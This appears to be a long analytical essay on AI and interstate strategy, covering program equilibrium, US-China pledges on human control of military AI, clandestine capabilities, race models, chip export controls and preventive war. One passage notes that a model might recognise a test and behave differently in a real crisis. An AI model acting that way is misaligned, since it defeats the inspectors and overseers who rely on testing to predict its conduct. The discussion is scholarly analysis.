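Suppose each government hands its decision to a program that can read the other government's program. Government A submits a program that holds back if the other program is identical and races otherwise. If B submits the same program, both hold back and B gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program races and B gets at most 1. B therefore does best by copying A, and A has no reason to change its program either. Tennenholtz introduced this idea, called program equilibrium, in 2004. It solves a commitment problem without an outside enforcer,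 because each side can see in advance how the other will respond.

It works here because the program is short enough for anyone to follow. A modern AI system's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training, and an inspector can't yet predict from them what the system will do in a crisis. Two governments could confirm they were running identical copies of a model and still not know how either copy would behave.

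An inspector with a copy of the model could test it in thousands of imaginary crises. This is an advantage over a human leader, whom nobody can copy and test. But GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline, which shows how testers could miss something by leaving out one kind of situation. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently in a real crisis.

Even perfect knowledge of the model would not be enough, because its owner could replace it after the inspection, feed it false information or keep a second system that overrides it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* similarly points out that the owner of a simple device can arrange its surroundings so that it doesn't work as expected. It also notes that simple devices suit destructive threats better than complicated agreements. A tripwire can set off a bomb but can't judge whether a rival has kept a treaty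 on AI research.

### Promises to keep a human in control

States can also promise not to hand such decisions to machines. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having made some such commitment, but Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia has not. This disagreement suggests that it would also be hard to agree that a state had broken such a promise.

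Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding on military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The main account comes from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who described it on television the next day. VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included it. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency said more generally that Xi had called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

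The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing at least two different promises. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. If an officer orders an attack and the drones then choose their own targets, the attack violates the first promise but not the second.

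The difference matters because both countries want faster and more autonomous forces. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* that the United States announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army hopes AI will let it decide and act faster than its opponents. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they must still decide what counts as a major action and how much human involvement is enough.

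A human can be involved without having much control. Perimeter might satisfy the nuclear pledge because officers would have made the final decision to launch, but almost everything they knew would have come from sensors. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation may do little more than press a button. People can also trust computers too much, which is called automation bias. Samotin (2026) notes that there is still little evidence on how militaries interact with AI. Liao warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations, whatever they are, unless there are clear limits on which decisions humans must make.

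The clearest breach would be an AI system that could launch a major attack without human approval. From the outside, it might look the same as one that needed approval, and insiders who knew the difference would have reason to stay silent. A rival might learn of it from a spy, or grow suspicious if drones kept finding new targets after the rival had jammed their communications. Even then, the owner could say that an officer had approved the targets beforehand. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but it would be of little use until someone noticed a breach.

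A government's reason for automating affects whether others will notice. If it wants to frighten a rival with an automatic threat, it has to tell the rival, which reveals that it has broken its pledge. If it only wants its weapons to react faster, it gains nothing by disclosing the change. The pledges are therefore better at discouraging open doomsday threats than at stopping armies from quietly giving machines more control.

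## Secret capabilities, disclosure and arms races

A state that wants to frighten a rival with a weapon has to let the rival know about it, but some weapons stop working once the rival knows. A state that finds a flaw in the software controlling an enemy's missiles may be able to use it to stop a launch, but the enemy will fix the flaw if the state's diplomats mention it in a negotiation. This is the disclosure dilemma, and Green and Long call the weapons that cause it "clandestine capabilities" in *Conceal or Reveal?*.

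### When states reveal their secrets

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. On the visible evidence, A has a 0.3 chance of winning and B has 0.7. But A has secretly broken into B's command network, which raises A's chance to 0.7. A now wants at least 0.6 to settle. B doesn't know about the break-in and still puts its chance at 0.7, so it also wants at least 0.6. These demands total 1.2, so no settlement satisfies both.

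A could try to correct B's mistake by revealing its access. If B then closed the gap completely, A's chance of winning would fall back to 0.3 and B would concede at most 0.4, so A does better to say nothing and fight. But if B could reduce A's chance only to 0.6, it would concede up to 0.7, and A might get more by revealing its access than by fighting. In general, A can gain from disclosure only if B's countermeasures would lower A's chance of winning by less than the two sides' combined cost of war, which is 0.2 here.

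Earlier research emphasised that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long think this applies more to crises and wars than to long peacetime competitions. According to Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, they argue that a state in such a competition is also trying to impress its allies, its voters and undecided countries. The political gains from revealing a capability can outweigh the loss of a military advantage that the state may never use.

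Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when the rival may be unable to counter it. The first condition makes sense because a state with another way of doing the same damage loses less if the rival counters the capability it revealed. Their main case is the Cold War contest between Soviet missile submarines and the American forces hunting them. As the submarines and the methods of finding them improved, both governments had to keep reconsidering what to hide.

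A state can also reveal part of a secret. Holmes suggests showing that a missile can hit ships from a certain distance while hiding how its sensors work. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* studies several American examples of partial disclosure, including the B-2 stealth bomber. But observers may judge a weapon by its looks. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet warships, which carried missiles and guns in plain view on deck, with American ones, which stored missiles inside the hull. The American ships were better but looked less impressive. Holmes adds that total secrecy can also make a weapon less effective, because crews who never practise with it under realistic conditions may use it badly.

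### Hidden access to nuclear command

A state can display its nuclear missiles without losing much of their deterrent value, because a rival that has seen them still can't stop them all. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that cyber operations are nearly the opposite, and that combining the two is dangerous. A state that has hacked a rival's nuclear command system can't reveal its advantage without risking it, so the rival goes on relying on a deterrent that may no longer work.

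Each side then has a reason to stand firm. In a nuclear crisis, both governments normally expect war to be ruinous, which leaves room for a deal even if both are too optimistic about winning. Suppose war would do 0.5 of damage to each side instead of 0.1. B, which puts its chance of winning at 0.7, would then accept as little as 0.2. But A believes its hidden access would stop most of the retaliation, so it expects only 0.1 of damage and wants at least 0.6. Any split giving A between 0.6 and 0.8 would satisfy both. B doesn't offer one because it thinks A would probably lose a war and could hardly survive it, so B waits for A to back down, and A attacks.

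Many analysts worry more about attacks that the victim notices, since the victim may fire its missiles before it loses them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but point out that the victim might also realise it is weaker than it thought and compromise, which it can't do if it never finds out about the attack. They are generally sceptical of alarming claims about cyberwar, but present undetected attacks of this kind as a rare case in which the danger is real.

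Their evidence that a government would try this comes partly from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained during the Cold War. The documents allegedly described an American programme, Canopy Wing, that included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders to submarines in computer-simulated voices. Even if the documents were genuine, they show only that the United States wanted this ability.

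The attacker may also be wrong about its advantage. Its access depends on details of the target's software and procedures, which can change without warning, and it can't rehearse the attack on the real system without risking discovery. If A's access fails, A and B will both have gone to war on a false estimate. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 wargame study, found that overconfidence in cyber exploits encouraged players to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. It describes this as a greater danger than vulnerable players' tendency to automate their weapons or hand launch authority to subordinates.

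### What could prove that a state has powerful AI

A state that wants others to believe its claims about its AI needs evidence that a suspicious rival would accept. The easiest evidence to produce is a score on a published benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. A weaker state could fake a high score by training its model on the questions, reporting only the best of many attempts, or secretly passing the questions to a stronger foreign model. An independent examiner could prevent most of this by using questions the state hasn't seen.

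Even an accurate score may not come from the government's most capable model. The score can still support a threat, because a threat requires proof only that the state has at least a certain level of capability. But it does little to support a promise of restraint, because the rival needs to know that the state has nothing more capable.

A private demonstration is harder to fake if the rival's visiting experts choose the problem, because a host that chooses it can prepare the answer in advance. If the visitors can also check that nobody outside is helping, the host needs a model that can solve the problem. That model might be stolen, but the host would still have the capability. The host can also follow Holmes's advice and let the visitors see what the model does without letting them copy it.

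AI could make the disclosure dilemma less severe for cyber weapons. A state that shows a rival a software flaw normally loses the use of it, but it loses little if its AI model can find another the following week. That would meet Green and Long's condition about duplication. However, the rival may use its own models to find and fix the remaining flaws.

Large data centres are visible even if their owner wants to hide them. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be very hard to hide because of its buildings, energy use and supply chains. A weaker state could put up empty halls, but it would struggle to imitate the power use and chip purchases for long. This evidence shows how much computing a state has, but not whether the state is using it to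 train a powerful model or, for example, to run a shopping site. Katzke and Futerman also concede that developers may learn to spread training across many sites or to do it with far less computing.

A published score is the easiest of these signals to fake, and a demonstration on the rival's own problem is the hardest. Governments will probably see far more scores and buildings than demonstrations, because a demonstration requires the two rivals to cooperate.

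### Two kinds of race

If neither side can be sure what the other has, both may hurry. Whether they could agree to stop depends on what each wants to do when the other holds back. The race in the last section, which two governments escaped by submitting identical programs, was a prisoner's dilemma. In these tables, A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
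| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a reassuring message from B makes no difference, because A would want to take advantage of a rival that held back. In the trust dilemma, A wants to do whatever B does, whether that is holding back or racing. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but may each be tempted to leave and chase a hare. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same.

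The tables differ only in the payoff for racing alone, which is 4 in one and 2 in the other. Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing implies the lower figure. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might go to war to stop the project. Losing control of the system would be catastrophic, because it could overpower any army. Whoever controlled it could also overpower their own government, so even a successful American project might end American democracy. A government that believed all this would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

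Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 if both states hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so. They conclude that states could cooperate even if their means of checking on each other were far from perfect.

That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for a state that holds back while its rival races. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, that state could lose its independence. Changing its payoff to −100 raises the required confidence from 11% to 93%. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race would be nearly as bad for everyone. If both sides get −90 when both race, the figure drops to 56%. The required confidence depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to join the race, compared with how much better mutual restraint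 is than winning alone. People who agree that superintelligence is dangerous can still disagree about that comparison.

### Which beliefs lead to which race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice in more detail. Each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its systems safe, which slows it down. A safe victory is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. Both states lose C in a disaster, and C can be larger than 1.

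For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these results:

| | Both race if C is | The outcome depends on trust if C is | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck matters a lot, winner takes everything | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Luck matters less, winner takes everything | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Luck matters less, loser keeps 0.3 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

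The first column is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a trust dilemma. In the third, each state pauses even if the other races. A state moves from left to right as its fear of disaster grows. Racing becomes more attractive when the winner gains more, or when a small lead in speed makes victory more certain.

A large lead changes the result. Suppose luck matters a lot, the winner takes everything, and one state would have a 90% chance of winning if both made the same choice. The leader pauses regardless of what its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The trailing state keeps racing unless it puts C above about 2.2, since the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

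When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence, but safely. "Pause" here is therefore closer to careful development than to a ban. The model also assumes that the two states agree on how bad a disaster would be and that pausing removes the risk completely.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people are more worried about losing control of AI. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. But public worry doesn't show how a government weighs the risk of disaster against the risk of losing the race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he values victory highly. They also judge that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are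 right but Washington disagrees, the United States could start a race in the mistaken belief that China is already committed to one.

Tan's conclusion that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference seems to contradict all this. The disagreement is over whether holding back reduces the danger. In Tan's model, the rival will deploy its system if the first state waits, and the risk is the same whoever goes first, so waiting only changes whose system might cause the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues assume that a careful winner avoids disaster, so caution has some value. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which states can hold back if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. He notes that the states in that model choose before the race begins, whereas those in his are already racing.

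Fear of disaster can speed up a race if each side thinks its own system is safer than the other's. Suppose A would lose 100 in a disaster, and thinks its own system carries a 10% risk and B's carries 20%. Winning the race then reduces A's expected loss by 10, on top of anything else it gains by winning. If A would lose 1,000, the reduction is 100. Tan calls this reduction the "saviour premium". When B believes the same about its own system, a frightening warning about AI gives both sides a reason to hurry.

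### When knowing more makes both sides less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) found, in an early formal model of an AI race, that the danger increased when teams knew more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. This is surprising, since it seems natural that rivals would race less if they knew more about each other.

A simple version with two teams shows why. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its system works without disaster. Its score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the team with the higher score wins. A safe victory is worth 1, and defeat and disaster are both worth 0.

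If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If both know that one team leads by 0.1, the risk rises to 90%. A leader that chose 0.5 would lose to a rival that chose just under 0.4, and the rival can gain by undercutting the leader until the leader lowers its safety level to 0.1. If the lead were 0.6, the leader could choose 0.6 without being undercut, and the risk would be only 40%.

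| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 50% |
| The leader is 0.1 ahead | 90% |
| The leader is 0.6 ahead | 40% |
| The exact lead, averaged over all possible leads | 67% |

Knowing a rival's progress makes both sides less careful when the race turns out to be close. Roussel and colleagues cite both Armstrong's paper and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) to support the point that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly level. News of a wide gap can have the opposite effect, since the leader has room to slow down and the other side is less likely to catch up by taking risks.

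The size of the effect depends on the payoffs. The teams in this example consider disaster no worse than defeat, so they have nothing to lose by risking it. If they feared disaster more, they would stop undercutting each other sooner.

These results are compatible with Katzke and Futerman's case for openness, because the two arguments concern different information. In a trust dilemma, each state needs to know whether its rival is racing at all. Armstrong's teams are all racing, and they learn how far each has got. Unfortunately, the same evidence often reveals both. A satellite picture of a huge new data centre might show that a rival has broken an agreement and that it has nearly caught up.

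Tan thinks the effect of openness would change during the race. Early on, reliable monitoring could show a leading state that its rival is years from deploying a system, so the leader can take its time over safety. Near the end, the same monitoring could show the trailing state that it is about to lose. It might then deploy an unsafe system at once, because a government that dreads coming second may accept a very large risk of disaster.

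Tan argues for this final sprint in words but doesn't derive it from his equations. The argument also requires the state that is behind to have something it can deploy. But the reasoning is plausible, and it suggests that monitoring needs to be paired with a way to make defeat less terrible. Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits, which reduces the reward for deploying first.

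### Export controls as a message

The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China. This slows Chinese developers and also gives Beijing evidence about what Washington wants.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its controls on chip sales to cover rented computing power. Chinese companies had been using American chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule can also cover chips already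 installed in a data centre if the owner begins renting them to such companies.

If the controls work, they widen the American lead. In the simple race above, a wider lead lets the leader be more careful. This is a safety argument for the controls, but it holds only if the leader spends the extra time on safety. Also, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that has fallen well behind may keep racing even when the leader pauses.

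The controls are costly for the United States because American companies lose sales, so they show that Washington cares a great deal about staying ahead, but not why. A government would accept that cost whether it wanted time to make AI safe or wanted to dominate China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reports. A government with more aggressive aims would give the same defensive reason.

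In the trust dilemma above, each side holds back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at 60%, and the new rule lowers its estimate to 40%. China would then switch from holding back to racing. It would race more slowly without American chips, but Washington would have helped to start the race. If China was already racing, or saw the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, the controls would not have this drawback for the United States.

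The timing of the November rule made it harder to interpret. The Commerce Department issued it just as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens or takes punitive measures on technology before such meetings. Beijing could have seen the rule as something Trump would give up in return for concessions. But the department was also under pressure at home over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. The week before, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company was suspected of diverting chips, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). If the rule was mainly a response to that scandal, it is weak evidence of American strategy, and a Chinese concession might not have got it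 withdrawn.

Beijing also has reason to doubt that any particular rule will last. The November rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. That doubt weakens the controls as a threat. It also weakens a promise to relax them, because a later administration could bring them back.

China's response may also be a signal. Bessent said that Chinese companies could still buy the H200 with a licence but had ordered few, because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought China's chips were probably many years behind. If Beijing is turning down useful chips now so that it won't depend on American ones later, it is accepting a loss that makes sense mainly for a government that expects the rivalry to continue. The companies might also have commercial reasons for ordering few, such as fear that Washington would cut off supplies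 after they had built their systems around the H200.

The controls also affect how much each side knows. The new rule expects exporters to keep records of foreign data centres' checks on who owns their customers. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. American officials could use this information to estimate how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad, but they will learn less from it as those companies move their work to Chinese chips in Chinese data centres.

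## When power is shifting: preventive attack and the commitment problem

A state that is losing a race can speed up, accept second place, or attack while it still has a good chance of winning a war. Strategists call the last option a preventive attack, meaning force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Such an attack ought to be avoidable, because the rising state gains from peace and could compensate its rival for keeping it. Powell (2006) showed why that compensation can fall short even when neither side has any secrets.

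### How large a rise can be before it causes war

Suppose states A and B divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The winner of a war this year gets both prizes, the winner of a war next year gets only the second, and either war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A is growing stronger, so it would win a war with probability 0.3 this year and 0.8 next year. Each year A offers B a share, and B accepts it or fights.

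If B fights this year, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1, and next year will offer only what B could then expect from a war, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1 to B, so B attacks even if A offers it the whole prize this year.

The war leaves A with 0.5. A would do better to give B all of this year's prize and 0.3 of next year's, which would match the 1.3 B gets from war and leave A with 0.7. But once A is stronger, it will have no reason to hand over more than 0.1. B knows this, so it won't believe A's promise of 0.3.

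If the rise were smaller, A could avoid war by giving B enough of this year's prize. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.6, B could expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 next year, and the whole of this year's prize would bring B's total to 1.3, just enough to prevent an attack. If A's chance rose only to 0.5, A could keep 0.1 of this year's prize and still avoid war. A lasting advantage is harder to offset, because A can hand over only one year's prize before A becomes strong. With four later prizes instead of one, B would attack even if A's chance rose only from 0.3 to 0.4.

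Making war more costly leads B to wait only if war costs it more than 0.4. At a cost of 0.2 to each side, war this year is worth 1.2 to B, while waiting is worth at most 1 because A would offer it nothing next year. The result also depends on A making the offers. If B made next year's offer, it could keep 0.3 for itself, and A could just manage to buy it off despite a rise to 0.8.

### When B can't see what A is building

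In this example, A simply grows stronger, as a state does when its economy outpaces its rival's. But a state chooses whether to build a bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that if the rival can see that choice, the threat of a preventive attack should deter the state from building one, and peace should hold.

Suppose A reaches 0.8 only if it starts a weapons programme this year, and otherwise stays at 0.3. If A doesn't build, it gets 0.7 over the two years. If B sees A building and attacks, A gets 0.5. If A builds without B noticing, it can make the same offer this year as a state that isn't building, take 0.9 next year and end up with 1.2. A therefore does better on average by building unless the chance that B will notice and attack is above about 71%.

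B understands this temptation, so it may attack without proof that A is building. B can expect 0.6 next year if A isn't building, but only 0.1 if it is. If B thinks A is more than 60% likely to be building, it will attack no matter what A offers.

Now suppose B initially puts that likelihood at 30%, and that when a programme is real, B's spies send an alarming report 80% of the time. How much such a report should change B's estimate depends on how often the spies also send one about a harmless project.

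| Alarms about harmless projects | B's belief after an alarming report | What B does | Chance that the attack is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | Attacks | 13% |
| 20% | 63% | Attacks | 37% |
| 60% | 36% | Accepts a large enough offer | No attack |

Evidence is most likely to cause a mistaken war when it is somewhat unreliable. If almost anything can trigger a warning, B stops reacting to warnings, but then A has less to fear from building in secret. Debs and Monteiro add that the more effective a preventive attack would be, the more likely its target is to be innocent, because fear of such an attack will have deterred most of the states that might really have built the weapon.

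In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) study a state that observes a rival's nuclear efforts imperfectly over time. The state can wait for better evidence, but if it waits too long, the rival may acquire nuclear weapons.

### Osirak, Iraq and Iran

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, before it began operating. Israel believed that Iraq meant to use it to make plutonium for bombs. The attack did Israel little harm, because Iraq was fighting Iran and was in no position to retaliate, but it did not end the conflict between Israel and Iraq. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on Iraqi sources and found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route but also prompted a covert weapons programme that had not existed before.

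The American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is Debs and Monteiro's main illustration of a mistaken preventive war. The United States accused Iraq of hiding weapons of mass destruction. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and they found no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. They also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. This gave him a reason to stay ambiguous even if he had none, since proving it to Washington would also have reassured Tehran. But Washington had other reasons to remove Saddam, so it's hard to say how much the fear of a future Iraqi bomb mattered.

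Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran had enriched more than 400 kg of uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Yet American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran wasn't building a weapon. Iran may have been preserving the option to build one, and the attackers may have been responding to how fast it could build a bomb, whether or not it had decided to do so.

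President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites, while early American estimates of how long they had delayed the programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. The attackers had set the programme back but could no longer track part of it, as in Iraq after 1981.

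None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The cases also can't show how often a rival's rise leads to war, because each one involved an attack. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949 or China before its first in 1964, although American officials discussed doing so. In 1994 it considered bombing North Korea's reactor but held back, partly because North Korea could have retaliated against Seoul. States have usually let their rivals build nuclear weapons, especially when an attack would have led to heavy losses.

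### The dispute over AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that rapid advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. If any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, they expect its rivals to respond with preventive sabotage. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) of RAND analysed three scenarios for war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place these two assessments at opposite extremes.

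Part of the gap arises because each is predicting something different. A secret cyberattack that ruins a rival's training run is preventive action but not war, and a government might risk it without ever considering war. Open attack needs a stronger motive. A government would have to believe that AI could give its rival a decisive advantage, see this coming in time, expect an attack to prevent it and be willing to accept the consequences.

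### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

Patell and Guest use "decisive strategic advantage" to mean that a state can get its way in every field of power and keep that position indefinitely. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways superintelligence might provide such an advantage. Superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems, or it might speed up science and industry so much that its owner outgrows everyone else.

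In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon doubts that either would be enough. Before nuclear weapons, a state needed a large economy and army to resist invasion. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure. Fearon argues that AI could change this only if it enabled either a first strike that disarmed a nuclear rival or a nearly perfect defence against retaliation.

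A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons all at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. Fearon can't see how any AI system could reliably estimate its chance of success, especially if the defender used decoys. Disabling the rival's command systems would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb delivered by underwater drone or along drug-smuggling routes.

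Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can yet say what it would be like. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon worries that a debate can't guide policy if it allows AI any power consistent with the laws of physics. On that assumption, he argues, the only rational course would be to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

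Fearon argues convincingly that no sensible leader would risk the country's cities on an untested plan, but his argument is less reassuring about war in general. He accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike and help a state seize territory its nuclear rival doesn't regard as vital. In the two-year example, B attacked to stop its rival's chance of victory from rising to 0.8, which is well short of certainty.

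If Fearon is right, there is also less reason to race. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the winner of the AGI race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. If AGI threatens deterrence, the danger will be grave whoever wins.

### Would rivals see it coming?

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes RAND's finding that attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. These beliefs match the conditions for war in Powell's model, where B attacks because A's rise is large, fast and durable. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns that government advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI might become help them to prepare, but may also give them a reason to attack.

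Rendall and colleagues think disbelief in superintelligence may be helping to keep the peace. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That could change if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, but by then there might be little time to act. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage warns that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Cold War governments had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build contacts between their armed forces.

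The most dangerous shift in power is probably one of moderate speed, which gives leaders enough warning to act but not enough to find out what their rival is doing. A very fast shift might be over before any government had agreed to attack, and a slow one would leave time to adapt.

Governments could easily misread the evidence. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way could mistake a commercial project for a military one, which is the kind of false alarm that leads B to attack an innocent rival.

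### Would an attack stop the project?

Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotaging an AI project would be relatively easy, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that cyberattacks would work. Missiles could wreck a data centre, but the developer might have copied its models to other sites, and its researchers would still know how to train new ones. Brundage notes that a country may also operate data centres abroad, so the attacker might have to bomb a third state.

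The attacks on Iraq and Iran suggest that a strike would delay a project and push it into secrecy. That delay could matter more in an AI race than it did for Israel in 1981. If B is close behind A, six months might be enough for B to take the lead, so B wouldn't need to end A's project. But A would then be falling behind and would have the same reason to attack.

### Could the attacker bear the cost?

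The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if the alternative was letting a rival gain a decisive advantage. They quote Hendrycks and colleagues on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing would be worse than risking nuclear war.

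To see how these judgements combine, suppose B considers domination by A and nuclear war equally disastrous. An attack might start a nuclear war. If it doesn't, it either stops A's project or leaves B facing the same danger as before. The table gives the highest risk of nuclear war at which B would still attack.

| Chance that A will dominate B if B does nothing | Chance that an attack would stop A's project | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
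|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 3% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% |
| 60% | 30% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 55% |

Governments that reason in the same way can therefore reach opposite conclusions. One that accepted Fearon's argument would put the chance of domination far below 10%, and would attack only if nuclear war was very unlikely to follow. But a government that shared the fears of Hendrycks and his co-authors might attack even at a high risk of nuclear war.

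A rival's estimate of the chance that the United States will dominate it depends on several beliefs. Patell and Guest point out that the rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that Washington is on track to get one, or that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gives each of these three claims a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the overall chance is only 12.5%. A believable American promise of restraint would lower it further.

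Burdette and Demelash's low estimate seems the better supported one for open war between nuclear powers. Governments have held back from attacking rivals that could do far less damage than China or the United States. The estimate is less comforting for a country without nuclear weapons that builds powerful AI or hosts data centres for somebody else, because an attack on it would look more like the one on Osirak.

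### Keeping a monopoly, and other routes to war

Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, and the later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this. Consistent with this, Bas and Coe (2012) argue in *Arms Diffusion and War* that when one side already has a new weapon, war is more likely if the other side would gain a large, likely and durable shift in power by acquiring it. A state that already had AGI would also know what AGI could do, and might use it to attack with fewer losses.

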